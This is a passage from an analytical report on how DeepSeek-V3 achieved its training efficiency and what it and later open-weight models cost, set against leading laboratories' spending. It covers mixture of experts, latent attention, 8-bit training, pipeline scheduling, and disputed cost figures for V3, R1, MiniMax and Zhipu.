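| MATH, competition mathematics | 37.2 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| HumanEval, coding | 40.2 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 53.7 |

Both changes helped on mathematics and coding and slightly lowered the score on general knowledge. The largest gain, nine points on HumanEval from multi-token prediction, amounts to only about 15 of the test's 164 problems. Multi-token prediction also barely changed how well the model predicted text, so a researcher who measured efficiency by loss, as many studies of algorithmic progress do, would find almost no saving from it.

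The bias method improved text prediction a little more, but a further experiment suggests that the bias wasn't essential. On a model with three billion parameters, the loss was 2.085 with the usual penalty, applied to each text separately, and 2.080 with either the bias method or a penalty applied across a whole batch of texts. The improvement apparently came from allowing experts to be used unevenly within a single text, so that some could specialise in a subject such as mathematics. Other developers could get the same improvement with a small change to the older method.

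Multi-token prediction has a clearer benefit after training, when the extra module can predict one token ahead and the main model can check several predictions at once. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are correct, which makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. This speedup did not reduce the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for training.

### Storing less for each token

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, mainly reduces the memory needed to run a model. Attention has many parallel parts, called heads, each of which compares the current token with earlier tokens. While generating text, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token and every head so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations, these keys and values can take up a large part of a chip's memory.

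V3 instead stores one compressed list for each token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values for all the heads from it. The list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, making 576. Ordinary attention with V3's 128 heads, each with 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768, or 57 times as many. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, V3 needs

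576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token.

This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' paper, which gives about 70 kilobytes per token for V3, 516 for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama and Qwen models use an older way of saving memory, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's record would take 7 gigabytes and Llama's would take 52.

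This does little to reduce the cost of pre-training, because the whole text is available at once and the model doesn't have to build up a record token by token. DeepSeek did save some training memory by compressing another part of attention and by recalculating certain values on the backward pass instead of storing them. The method could also have helped if it made V3 learn better, but there is little evidence that it did. The V3 report contains no ablation of it. Epoch AI notes that the method performed better than two other memory-saving designs in DeepSeek's tests for V2, but isn't sure how far to trust those results. Interconnects mentions that the method may reduce quality.

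Latent attention also needs more arithmetic when the model generates text. Epoch AI calculates that attention takes as many operations as the rest of V3 once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B. That mattered when DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write many long answers. With answers averaging 4,000 tokens, attention roughly doubled the operations needed to generate each token.

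### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers had usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications, which make up the bulk of the computation, with 8-bit numbers in a format called FP8. Training still takes the same number of operations, but the H800 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers also take up half the memory and take half the time to send to another chip.

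Using fewer bits makes rounding errors larger, because an 8-bit number can have at most 256 different values. To use that small range well, a program scales a group of numbers so that the largest just fits. If the group is a whole matrix, one unusually large number pushes many of the others close to zero. DeepSeek used much smaller groups, scaling the values passing through the model in sets of 128 and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128.

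The H800 chips also made 8-bit calculations less accurate. Multiplying two matrices means adding up thousands of products, and the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when the products come from 8-bit numbers. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2%. It therefore moved the total to a more precise 32-bit store after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention calculation, at higher precision. Interconnects points out that converting only part of the training to 8 bits yields less than the theoretical twofold gain.

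The ablations compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on models with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters, and the difference in loss stayed below 0.25%. The choice of groups mattered a great deal. When DeepSeek also grouped some of the values on the backward pass into 128-by-128 blocks, the 16-billion-parameter model failed to train properly on about 300 billion tokens. These tests measured quality, not training time, so it is unclear how much of the possible doubling in speed DeepSeek obtained.

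### Keeping the chips busy

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. It has nearly the same computing speed, but the connection between chips in the same server, NVLink, runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Interconnects quotes SemiAnalysis's assessment that the slower link doesn't restrict most ways of dividing up the work. Zhao and colleagues call the slower link a significant challenge and say it led them to avoid tensor parallelism in training, a common technique in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and constantly exchange partial results.

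Mixture of experts creates heavy traffic between chips, because most of the experts that a token needs are on other chips. V3 represents a token as a list of 7,168 numbers and would have to send it to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that, at two bytes per number, this comes to about 10²⁰ bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. Sending all of it over InfiniBand, the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip would take about 11 days. That includes only sending tokens to the experts on the forward pass. With the return trip and the backward pass included, communication could easily take longer than the 55 days the whole run lasted.

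DeepSeek cut traffic between servers by restricting each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink, which is about four times as fast, carries it to the right chips inside. This halves the InfiniBand traffic for a token whose eight experts would otherwise be in eight different servers. DeepSeek also sends tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halves the volume of data sent in that direction.

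Even then, communication took about as long as computation, so DeepSeek ran the two at the same time. Its schedule, DualPipe, is a variation on pipeline parallelism. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages, each on different chips, and passed each batch of text through the stages in small portions. In a simple pipeline, the later stages are idle until the first portion arrives, and other stages run out of work at the end. DualPipe reduces this idle time by feeding in portions from both ends. It also pairs the forward pass of one portion with the backward pass of another, so the chips can compute on one while they exchange data for the other.

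Suppose a pipeline has *P* stages, and that one portion takes a stage *F* seconds on the forward pass and *B* seconds on the backward pass. In the standard schedule, each stage is idle for

(*P* − 1)(*F* + *B*).

With DualPipe the idle time is

(*P*/2 − 1)(*O* + *B* − 3*W*),

where *O* is the time for an overlapping pair of passes and *W* is the part of the backward pass that calculates changes to the parameters. With 16 stages, the first factor falls from 15 to 7. In exchange, each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. DeepSeek could afford this because it had already spread the experts over so many chips.

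The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares these schedules by formula, without timing them against each other on V3. Zhao and colleagues later published timings for V3. One training step took 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent about 2.1 seconds waiting for work in the pipeline. Managing communication also occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

### The share of peak speed

V3's pre-training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The H800's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek therefore achieved about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

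Epoch AI put the share of the 8-bit peak at 23% because it assumed that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800, which plugs into an ordinary expansion slot. Zhao and colleagues have since described the cluster as using the faster version. They report an average speed of 39% to 44% of the 16-bit peak, which is higher than 35% because they count more operations. The 35% comes from the formula 6*ND*, which leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. Including them raises the count from 222 billion to about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an average speed of 39% of the peak. The 44% figure also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use.

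These calculations help test the suspicion, common in early 2025, that DeepSeek had understated the size of the run. Anyone can check the number of active parameters in the released model, but the number of tokens and the chip-hours are DeepSeek's own figures. If the company had claimed an implausibly short run, its chips would have had to work implausibly fast, but the reported figures imply a rather modest speed. Epoch AI concluded that the stated hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and attributed this to the communication between chips that mixture of experts requires.

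### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run took 30.84 million chip-hours. Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called this 11 times V3's total, which includes the 124,000 chip-hours DeepSeek spent after pre-training. For V3, the table includes only pre-training hours.

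| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama divided by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 |

Almost all of the difference in chip-hours comes from V3's smaller number of active parameters. Its shorter training text accounts for about 5%. Chip speed made no difference, since each of DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful arithmetic per second as each of Meta's.

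The equal speeds are surprising, given how much work DeepSeek put into 8-bit training and DualPipe. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek could have been up to twice as fast. Communication between experts probably cancelled out this advantage. If so, DeepSeek's engineering prevented a large increase in the cost per operation of training a sparse model on chips with slow connections. That increase would have wasted a good part of what sparsity saved, but preventing it didn't make V3 cheaper per operation than an equally sized dense model would have been for Meta to train.

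It would still be wrong to credit sparsity with an elevenfold gain in efficiency, because Llama is a weak baseline with a reputation for inefficiency. Interconnects wrote that DeepSeek's numbers "made Meta look wasteful with GPUs". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a stronger baseline. It is dense like Llama, but took only about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In DeepSeek's tests of the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, Qwen scored 58.3 on MMLU-Pro to Llama's 52.8, and 54.4 on MATH to Llama's 49.0. Llama was ahead on some other tests, including BBH, but the two were close overall.

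Alibaba had therefore roughly matched Llama with a fifth of the compute and without using sparsity. Qwen still took about 2.4 times as much compute as V3. V3 also scored higher, with 64.4 on MMLU-Pro and 61.6 on MATH, so a dense model like Qwen would have needed even more compute to equal it. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse.

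Sparsity doesn't account for all of this smaller factor either. DeepSeek used a larger share of mathematics and code in V3's training data than in V2's, and V3's lead was largest in those subjects. Epoch AI also thinks that DeepSeek may have had better data than Meta. The ablations test parts of the architecture and the number format, so they don't measure how much the data contributed. It seems fair to guess that sparsity, data and the smaller changes together gave a two- to fourfold saving over a good dense model of 2024. The elevenfold figure is correct for the two training runs it compares, but it is a poor measure of how much DeepSeek improved on other developers' methods.

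### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it invented

DeepSeek based most of these methods on published work. The table leaves out the Transformer and the many other standard components that V3 shares with its competitors.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Earlier work | DeepSeek's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations | Google, 2017, for language models | Many small experts and a shared one, published in January 2024 |
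| Balancing by bias | Idle time, with less harm to quality | Penalties for uneven use, from Google | The bias, published in August 2024 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory, mostly when running the model | Sharing keys and values between heads, from Google | The compressed record, published with V2 in May 2024 |
| 8-bit training | Time, memory and communication | Nvidia and others, 2022–2023 | Smaller groups and more precise sums, new in V3 |
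| DualPipe | Time spent waiting | Pipeline schedules from several groups, 2018–2023 | The two-way overlapping schedule, new in V3 |
| Multi-token prediction | Time when running the model | Meta, April 2024 | Making the predictions in sequence, new in V3 |

The method that saved the most operations was therefore seven years old, though DeepSeek had changed it considerably. V3's own inventions were mostly in engineering. For example, Nvidia already offered software for 8-bit training, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier open-weight model of this size that had used it.

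V3 is good evidence that a follower can build a strong model largely from published research. It is much weaker evidence that closed laboratories' private methods leak out quickly, because everything in the "earlier work" column had already been published. If Google and Meta had not published these results, DeepSeek would have had to find them independently or do without them.

Making the methods work together also took compute. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek tested each technique thoroughly on small models, tuned it briefly on large ones, and then combined everything in a single full run. If DeepSeek trained a separate model for each comparison in its published ablations of load balancing, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training, the 16- and 230-billion-parameter models together took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth as much as V3's pre-training. That is a far larger share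 than Zhipu reported for its trials of DeepSeek's sparse attention. The two sets of tests differ in number and purpose, but the contrast fits the idea that followers save much of the compute needed to find out what works.

Not every developer with access to the same papers could have done the same. Interconnects, whose author works on the open OLMo models, estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well. Some engineers replied that specialists in large-scale computing had been doing such things for years. Both views suggest that V3 owed more to skilled use of common knowledge than to a secret breakthrough. In early 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency, though outsiders could judge those laboratories' training methods only from the models they released.

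## What DeepSeek-V3 cost, and what followers spend in all

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying the hours its chips worked by a rental price. Each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. That makes 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the cost is

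2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek states that this leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

DeepSeek counted the GPU hours itself, and the hourly price is an assumption. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for other Chinese developers, which would put V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. As a rough check on the hours, the general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million for a model like V3, close to the reported number. They give a cost of only $2.9 million, mainly because the paper assumes a lower price for computing.

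The $5.576 million is also calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips for two months. At $30,000 each, a typical market price for an H100 at the time, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy. The lower figure is therefore what the run would cost a developer that could rent a cluster and already knew exactly how to train the model.

The 5,000 hours of post-training look especially low because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from an early model in its R1 reasoning series, and the total doesn't include the work behind that model.

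### What each disputed figure counts

In January 2025, many people compared the cost of V3's final training run with everything American companies had spent on AI. Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But DeepSeek had disclosed this omission, so the criticism applies better to people who repeated the number without mentioning it.

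*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the largest estimate of DeepSeek's spending, at about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, which is less suited to training. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two companies used them for trading, research and answering customers' requests as well as for training.

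This is consistent with the $5.576 million figure, because a company can own servers worth $1.6 billion and use less than $6 million worth of their time on one run. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run used about 0.6% of that. Patel and colleagues call the $6 million "wrong" as the cost of the model, and compare it to treating the cost of one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

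Patel and colleagues also give a more cautious figure, saying they are confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They attribute only about 20,000 H800s and H100s to DeepSeek, which would be worth $600 million at $30,000 each. They say the company had ordered many more H20s, which may account for much of the gap between their two figures.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated the cost of developing V3 itself. Laboratories usually test ideas in thousands of small runs before a big one, and he guessed that DeepSeek's experiments took two to four times the compute of the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, those experiments would have cost $11 million to $22 million, bringing the total for V3 to between $17 million and $28 million. He based the multiple on common practice, not on anything DeepSeek had disclosed. His own team fine-tuned about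 1,000 models while developing Tülu 3, an openly documented set of post-training methods, and DeepSeek's way of calculating cost would count only one of them.

Lambert also estimated that running the whole company for a year cost closer to $500 million. Most of that went on chips, and electricity and staff each added more than $10 million. If SemiAnalysis's $944 million covers the servers' working life, its two figures, added together and spread over four or five years, come to between $510 million and $640 million a year. That roughly agrees with Lambert's estimate, but the two are not independent, because Lambert used Dylan Patel's count of DeepSeek's chips.

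### The suspicion of hidden chips

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted, and everyone who has studied the company thinks it had many more than the 2,048 it used for V3. The stronger accusation is that V3's final training run used more chip-hours than DeepSeek reported.

Epoch AI checked the chips' speed and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its hours, though the check could miss a moderate understatement because DeepSeek could have done a larger run on slower chips. Even if DeepSeek had used twice the hours it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million, well below what American companies were spending on comparable models.

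Accounts of DeepSeek's chips conflict on whether the company had H100s, which American rules had always barred from export to China. Patel and colleagues believe it had about 10,000. Amodei infers that any it had must have been smuggled, while Nvidia called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant". The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed delivering the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions took effect, and that DeepSeek acknowledged using older A100 chips to prepare. Neither statement rules out H100s elsewhere in the company, and nobody has publicly settled the question. The answer matters for judging the export rules but has little bearing on what V3's final run cost.

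Other differences come from loose descriptions of the chips. Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, then corrected this to 50,000 Hopper chips of several kinds. Lambert's post describes Patel's estimate as 50,000 "A100 equivalent" chips, which would mean much less computing power, because an H100 or H800 has about three times the peak speed of an A100.

### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

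Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but objected to the comparison with American spending. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best-known model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he denied rumours that Anthropic had used a larger, more expensive model to produce it. Sonnet's training therefore cost several times as much as V3's, but far less than the billions cited in popular accounts.

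Amodei guessed that costs were falling fourfold a year, and argued that a model as good as Sonnet should therefore have been three to four times cheaper by early 2025. He thought V3 was worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek. Together, the two factors would make a model of V3's quality about eight times cheaper than Sonnet, and Amodei said that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

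His own dates imply a smaller expected saving. He says Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so the two runs were about seven to ten months apart. At fourfold a year, costs would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 with his allowance for V3's lower quality. V3 would then be exactly on trend if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million, which fits "a few $10M's" well.

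The result depends on two guesses, that training costs fall fourfold a year and that the models differ twofold in quality. If costs fell threefold a year instead, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet had cost $21 million to $28 million, and clearly ahead if Sonnet had cost $40 million. Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, so his argument can show that V3 was close to the trend but not whether it was ahead or behind.

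Amodei also had a stake in the conclusion, since he competed with DeepSeek and defended export controls. Outsiders can't verify what he said about Sonnet's cost or its lead on Anthropic's internal tests. But he conceded that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and "a good deal" cheaper, and he credited this to real innovations, mostly in engineering.

Others gave DeepSeek more credit. Lambert considered V3 extremely good for the compute it used, and probably better in that respect than some closed models. Patel and colleagues agreed with Amodei that costs were falling anyway, and noted that GPT-4o, which V3 beat on some tests, was seven months old. But they thought DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and capability, using innovations that the leading laboratories had not yet achieved. They expected Western companies to copy any improvement DeepSeek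 published almost immediately.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes from a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B that better methods could keep improving models even if the supply of compute stopped growing. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost $61.7 million at $2 an hour, but Llama is a weak baseline.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because V3 can be both a real advance and close to the trend. Costs keep falling only because developers keep finding better methods. Amodei thought the important change was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving. This supports the forecast of rapid catch-up, perhaps more than he intended, because it means a follower was keeping pace with the fall in costs and publishing its methods.

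His claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from American laboratories' is harder to accept. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024 on compute for research and development alone, ten times Lambert's figure for DeepSeek's yearly spending. The claim is more reasonable for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has grown about fourfold a year, which suggests roughly $1.7 billion for 2024.

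### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek later disclosed a much lower cost for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. According to CTV News, the January 2025 version of the R1 paper gave no cost, and DeepSeek added one when it published the work in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating example answers for the model to learn from took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

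This is the cost of teaching an existing model to reason at length. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that it comes on top of the cost of the base model, which the article puts at roughly $6 million. Together they cost just under $5.9 million. That total excludes the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek gives no hours.

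ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* mentions the base model too, but still treats the $294,000 as a refutation of Amodei's 2024 projection that a new model could eventually cost $100 billion. The $294,000 is the cost of adding a stage of training to a finished model, while Amodei was forecasting the cost of future leading models, so the two figures have little bearing on each other. CTV News similarly compares the $294,000 with Sam Altman's 2023 remark that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million, but Altman was talking about the base model, whose cost the $294,000 excludes.

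The disclosure does contradict one earlier claim by Patel and colleagues. They had concluded that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had, because the first version of the paper gave no compute figure. DeepSeek says the training took 512 chips less than 12 days, which a much smaller company could have managed. Either Patel and colleagues were wrong or DeepSeek left a great deal of work out of its disclosure.

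An independent estimate makes the first explanation more likely. In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated from R1's published training steps and answer lengths that the extra training probably cost about $1 million. The biggest unknown was how many questions DeepSeek used at each step. Epoch AI assumed 1,024, with 64 answers to each, and noted that half as many questions would halve the cost. Its estimate was more than three times the disclosed figure, but by either figure the reasoning stage cost little compared with V3.

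MiniMax, another Chinese developer, later reported a similar amount. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives the cost of reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 as $0.53 million, for three weeks on 512 H800s. This too is the cost of only one stage, because MiniMax started with an existing model and first trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

Prices added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.2 per million tokens of R1's output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, a 27-fold difference. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at little more than cost. The price difference therefore doesn't show what either company spent on training.

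### Experiments and final runs at MiniMax and Zhipu

MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which also operates as Z.ai, provide better evidence of what a follower spends in total. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu compared the companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models.

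They started with each model's training compute and estimated the cost as

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where the peak speed is in operations per second. For pre-training, they assumed that the chips reached between 15% and 35% of their peak. They allowed a quarter between the spending and a model's release, since companies pay for the computing before they have a product. The dollar amounts for final runs and other R&D in the table come from multiplying their percentages by total R&D compute spending.

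| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share used for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | About $480 million | About $32 million | About $27 million |
| Other R&D compute | About $4.5 billion | About $109 million | About $189 million |

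MiniMax spent more than three times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs, and Zhipu spent seven times as much. Most of this other spending probably went on experiments, but it also includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, although the total still includes the R&D spent on them. Zhipu's disclosed total covers only computing it bought from other companies, so adding the cost of its own chips would lower its share for final runs further.

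The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers wait for results or fix failed jobs, so a final run with 12% of the spending could account for a larger share of the computation.

If followers could copy what works, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than the leaders do. OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D computing for every dollar on final runs, so a follower that needed none of that exploration could, in principle, do the same runs for a tenth of the total. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, which is consistent with some saving of this kind, but Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, as Denain and Wu acknowledge, but their spending is evidence against the idea that copying removes the need for experiments.

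Lambert writes that the $5.5 million figure would have been accurate at face value if DeepSeek had released V3's training data and code as well as its parameters. Without the data and code, another developer has to hire expensive engineers to solve many of the same problems again. He expected it to be a few years before anyone could produce a model as good as V3 for that amount.

If V3's $5.576 million was between 9.6% and 22.6% of the relevant R&D compute spending, the shares given by Denain and Wu, its full development cost was roughly $25 million to $58 million. Lambert's range of $17 million to $28 million overlaps only the lower end of that estimate. The higher range is probably too high for V3 alone, because a company's R&D budget also pays for its other projects.

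Computing for R&D is also only part of the bill. Epoch AI divides the companies' expenses as follows, in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu AI, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included above | 86 | 48 |
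| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year. The figures for MiniMax's spending on R&D compute also conflict. Epoch AI gives $142 million for nine months here, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months that include those nine. Either the two use different definitions or one is wrong.

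Following the leaders evidently costs far more than a few million dollars. Zhipu spent $312 million in half a year, more than ten times what its final training runs cost over a whole year, and earned $27 million. MiniMax's expenses were nearly six times its revenue. Both companies needed investors willing to fund heavy losses, which is a serious obstacle for a developer that plans to give its models away.

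### Open-weight models since V3

Developers have published few costs for more recent models, and little evidence supports some widely repeated figures. In November 2025, CNBC cited a source, whose statement Willison quotes, as saying that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, replied that this was "not an official number". Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes him as saying that the cost was hard to measure because "a major part is research and experiments". He gave no other figure. It isn't clear whether the $4.6 million covers the base model, the later reasoning training or both.

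At V3's cost per operation, the training run for DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have cost roughly $16 million. The Decoder reports that the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That makes 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's pre-training. Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and price widen the cost estimate to between $12 million and $55 million. V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters per token, so training it on 32 trillion tokens would have cost about $4 million at V3's rate, less than V3 cost.

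Kimi K3's cost is harder to estimate because Moonshot didn't disclose the number or type of chips, the number of tokens or the chip-hours for its main pre-training, according to Tencent Technology's explainer on *Kimi K3*. The model uses about 104 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as V3, so each trillion tokens would cost about $1 million at V3's rate, compared with $360,000 for V3. Training it on as many tokens as V4-Pro would cost about $33 million. The real figure could be quite different, since Moonshot may have used more or fewer tokens and paid a different price for its chips.

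The best-documented Western models fall in a similar range. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model. At $2 an hour, those hours would cost $4.2 million and $12 million, although H200s usually rent for more than H800s. Apertus took more than twice V3's chip-hours for almost the same amount of text, largely because it is a dense model and uses nearly twice as many parameters for each token. The gpt-oss figure is a poor guide to what a follower would need to spend, because OpenAI could use its own unpublished research to build the model.

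| Model | Cost | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $0.53 million | Reinforcement learning only | Disclosed |
| gpt-oss-120b | $4.2 million | Training run | Disclosed hours, assumed price |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million | Unclear | One anonymous source, not confirmed |
| Apertus-70B | $12 million | Training run | Disclosed hours, assumed price |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About $16 million | Pre-training | Estimated from size and tokens |
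| Kimi K3 | | | Not disclosed |

If the estimates for V4-Pro and K3 are roughly right, final training runs for the strongest open-weight models now cost several times as much as V3's, but still only tens of millions of dollars. The companies need much more money than these runs cost. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DonanımHaber's *Kimi K3 ile ses getiren Moonshot AI*. That is about a hundred times the $33 million estimate for K3, but it would cover only about a month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

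### Comparing like with like

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final training run cost about four to nine times as much as V3's, if "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute by V3's $5.576 million gives a ratio of about 900, but that compares a leader's whole research programme with a follower's final run.

Including experiments doesn't necessarily raise the follower's spending relative to the leader's, because the leader also spends heavily on experiments. MiniMax spent about 7% as much as OpenAI on final runs and only 3% as much on all R&D compute. MiniMax may have avoided some exploration by following others, or it may simply have attempted less. The yearly rows in the table compare budgets, but these companies did not reach OpenAI's or Anthropic's level of capability with theirs. Only the rows that pair individual models come close to measuring the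 cost of matching an earlier model, and even there V3 was weaker than Sonnet on some important work.

The periods for MiniMax and Zhipu differ slightly from the leaders'. For total expenses, the table scales their nine-month and six-month figures up to a full year. Blank cells mean the leader's cost is unknown.

| What the figures count | Follower | Leader | Follower's cost as a share of leader's |
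|---|---|---|---|
| Final run at $2 a chip-hour | DeepSeek-V3, $5.6 million | Llama 3.1 405B, $61.7 million | 9% |
| Final run | DeepSeek-V3, $5.6 million | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $20–50 million | 11–28% |
| Final run and its experiments | DeepSeek-V3, $17–28 million (Lambert's estimate) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | |
| Reasoning training only | DeepSeek-R1, $0.29 million | OpenAI o1 | |
| Reasoning model with its base | DeepSeek-R1, $5.9 million | OpenAI o1 | |
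| Final runs in a year | MiniMax, $32 million | OpenAI, $480 million | 7% |
| Final runs in a year | Zhipu AI, $27 million | OpenAI, $480 million | 6% |
| R&D compute in a year | MiniMax, $141 million | OpenAI, $5 billion | 3% |
| R&D compute in a year | Zhipu AI, $216 million | OpenAI, $5 billion | 4% |
| All expenses in a year | MiniMax, about $420 million | Anthropic, $9.7 billion | 4% |
| All expenses in a year | Zhipu AI, about $620 million | Anthropic, $9.7 billion | 6% |

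## How much of the catch-up comes from training on a leader's outputs

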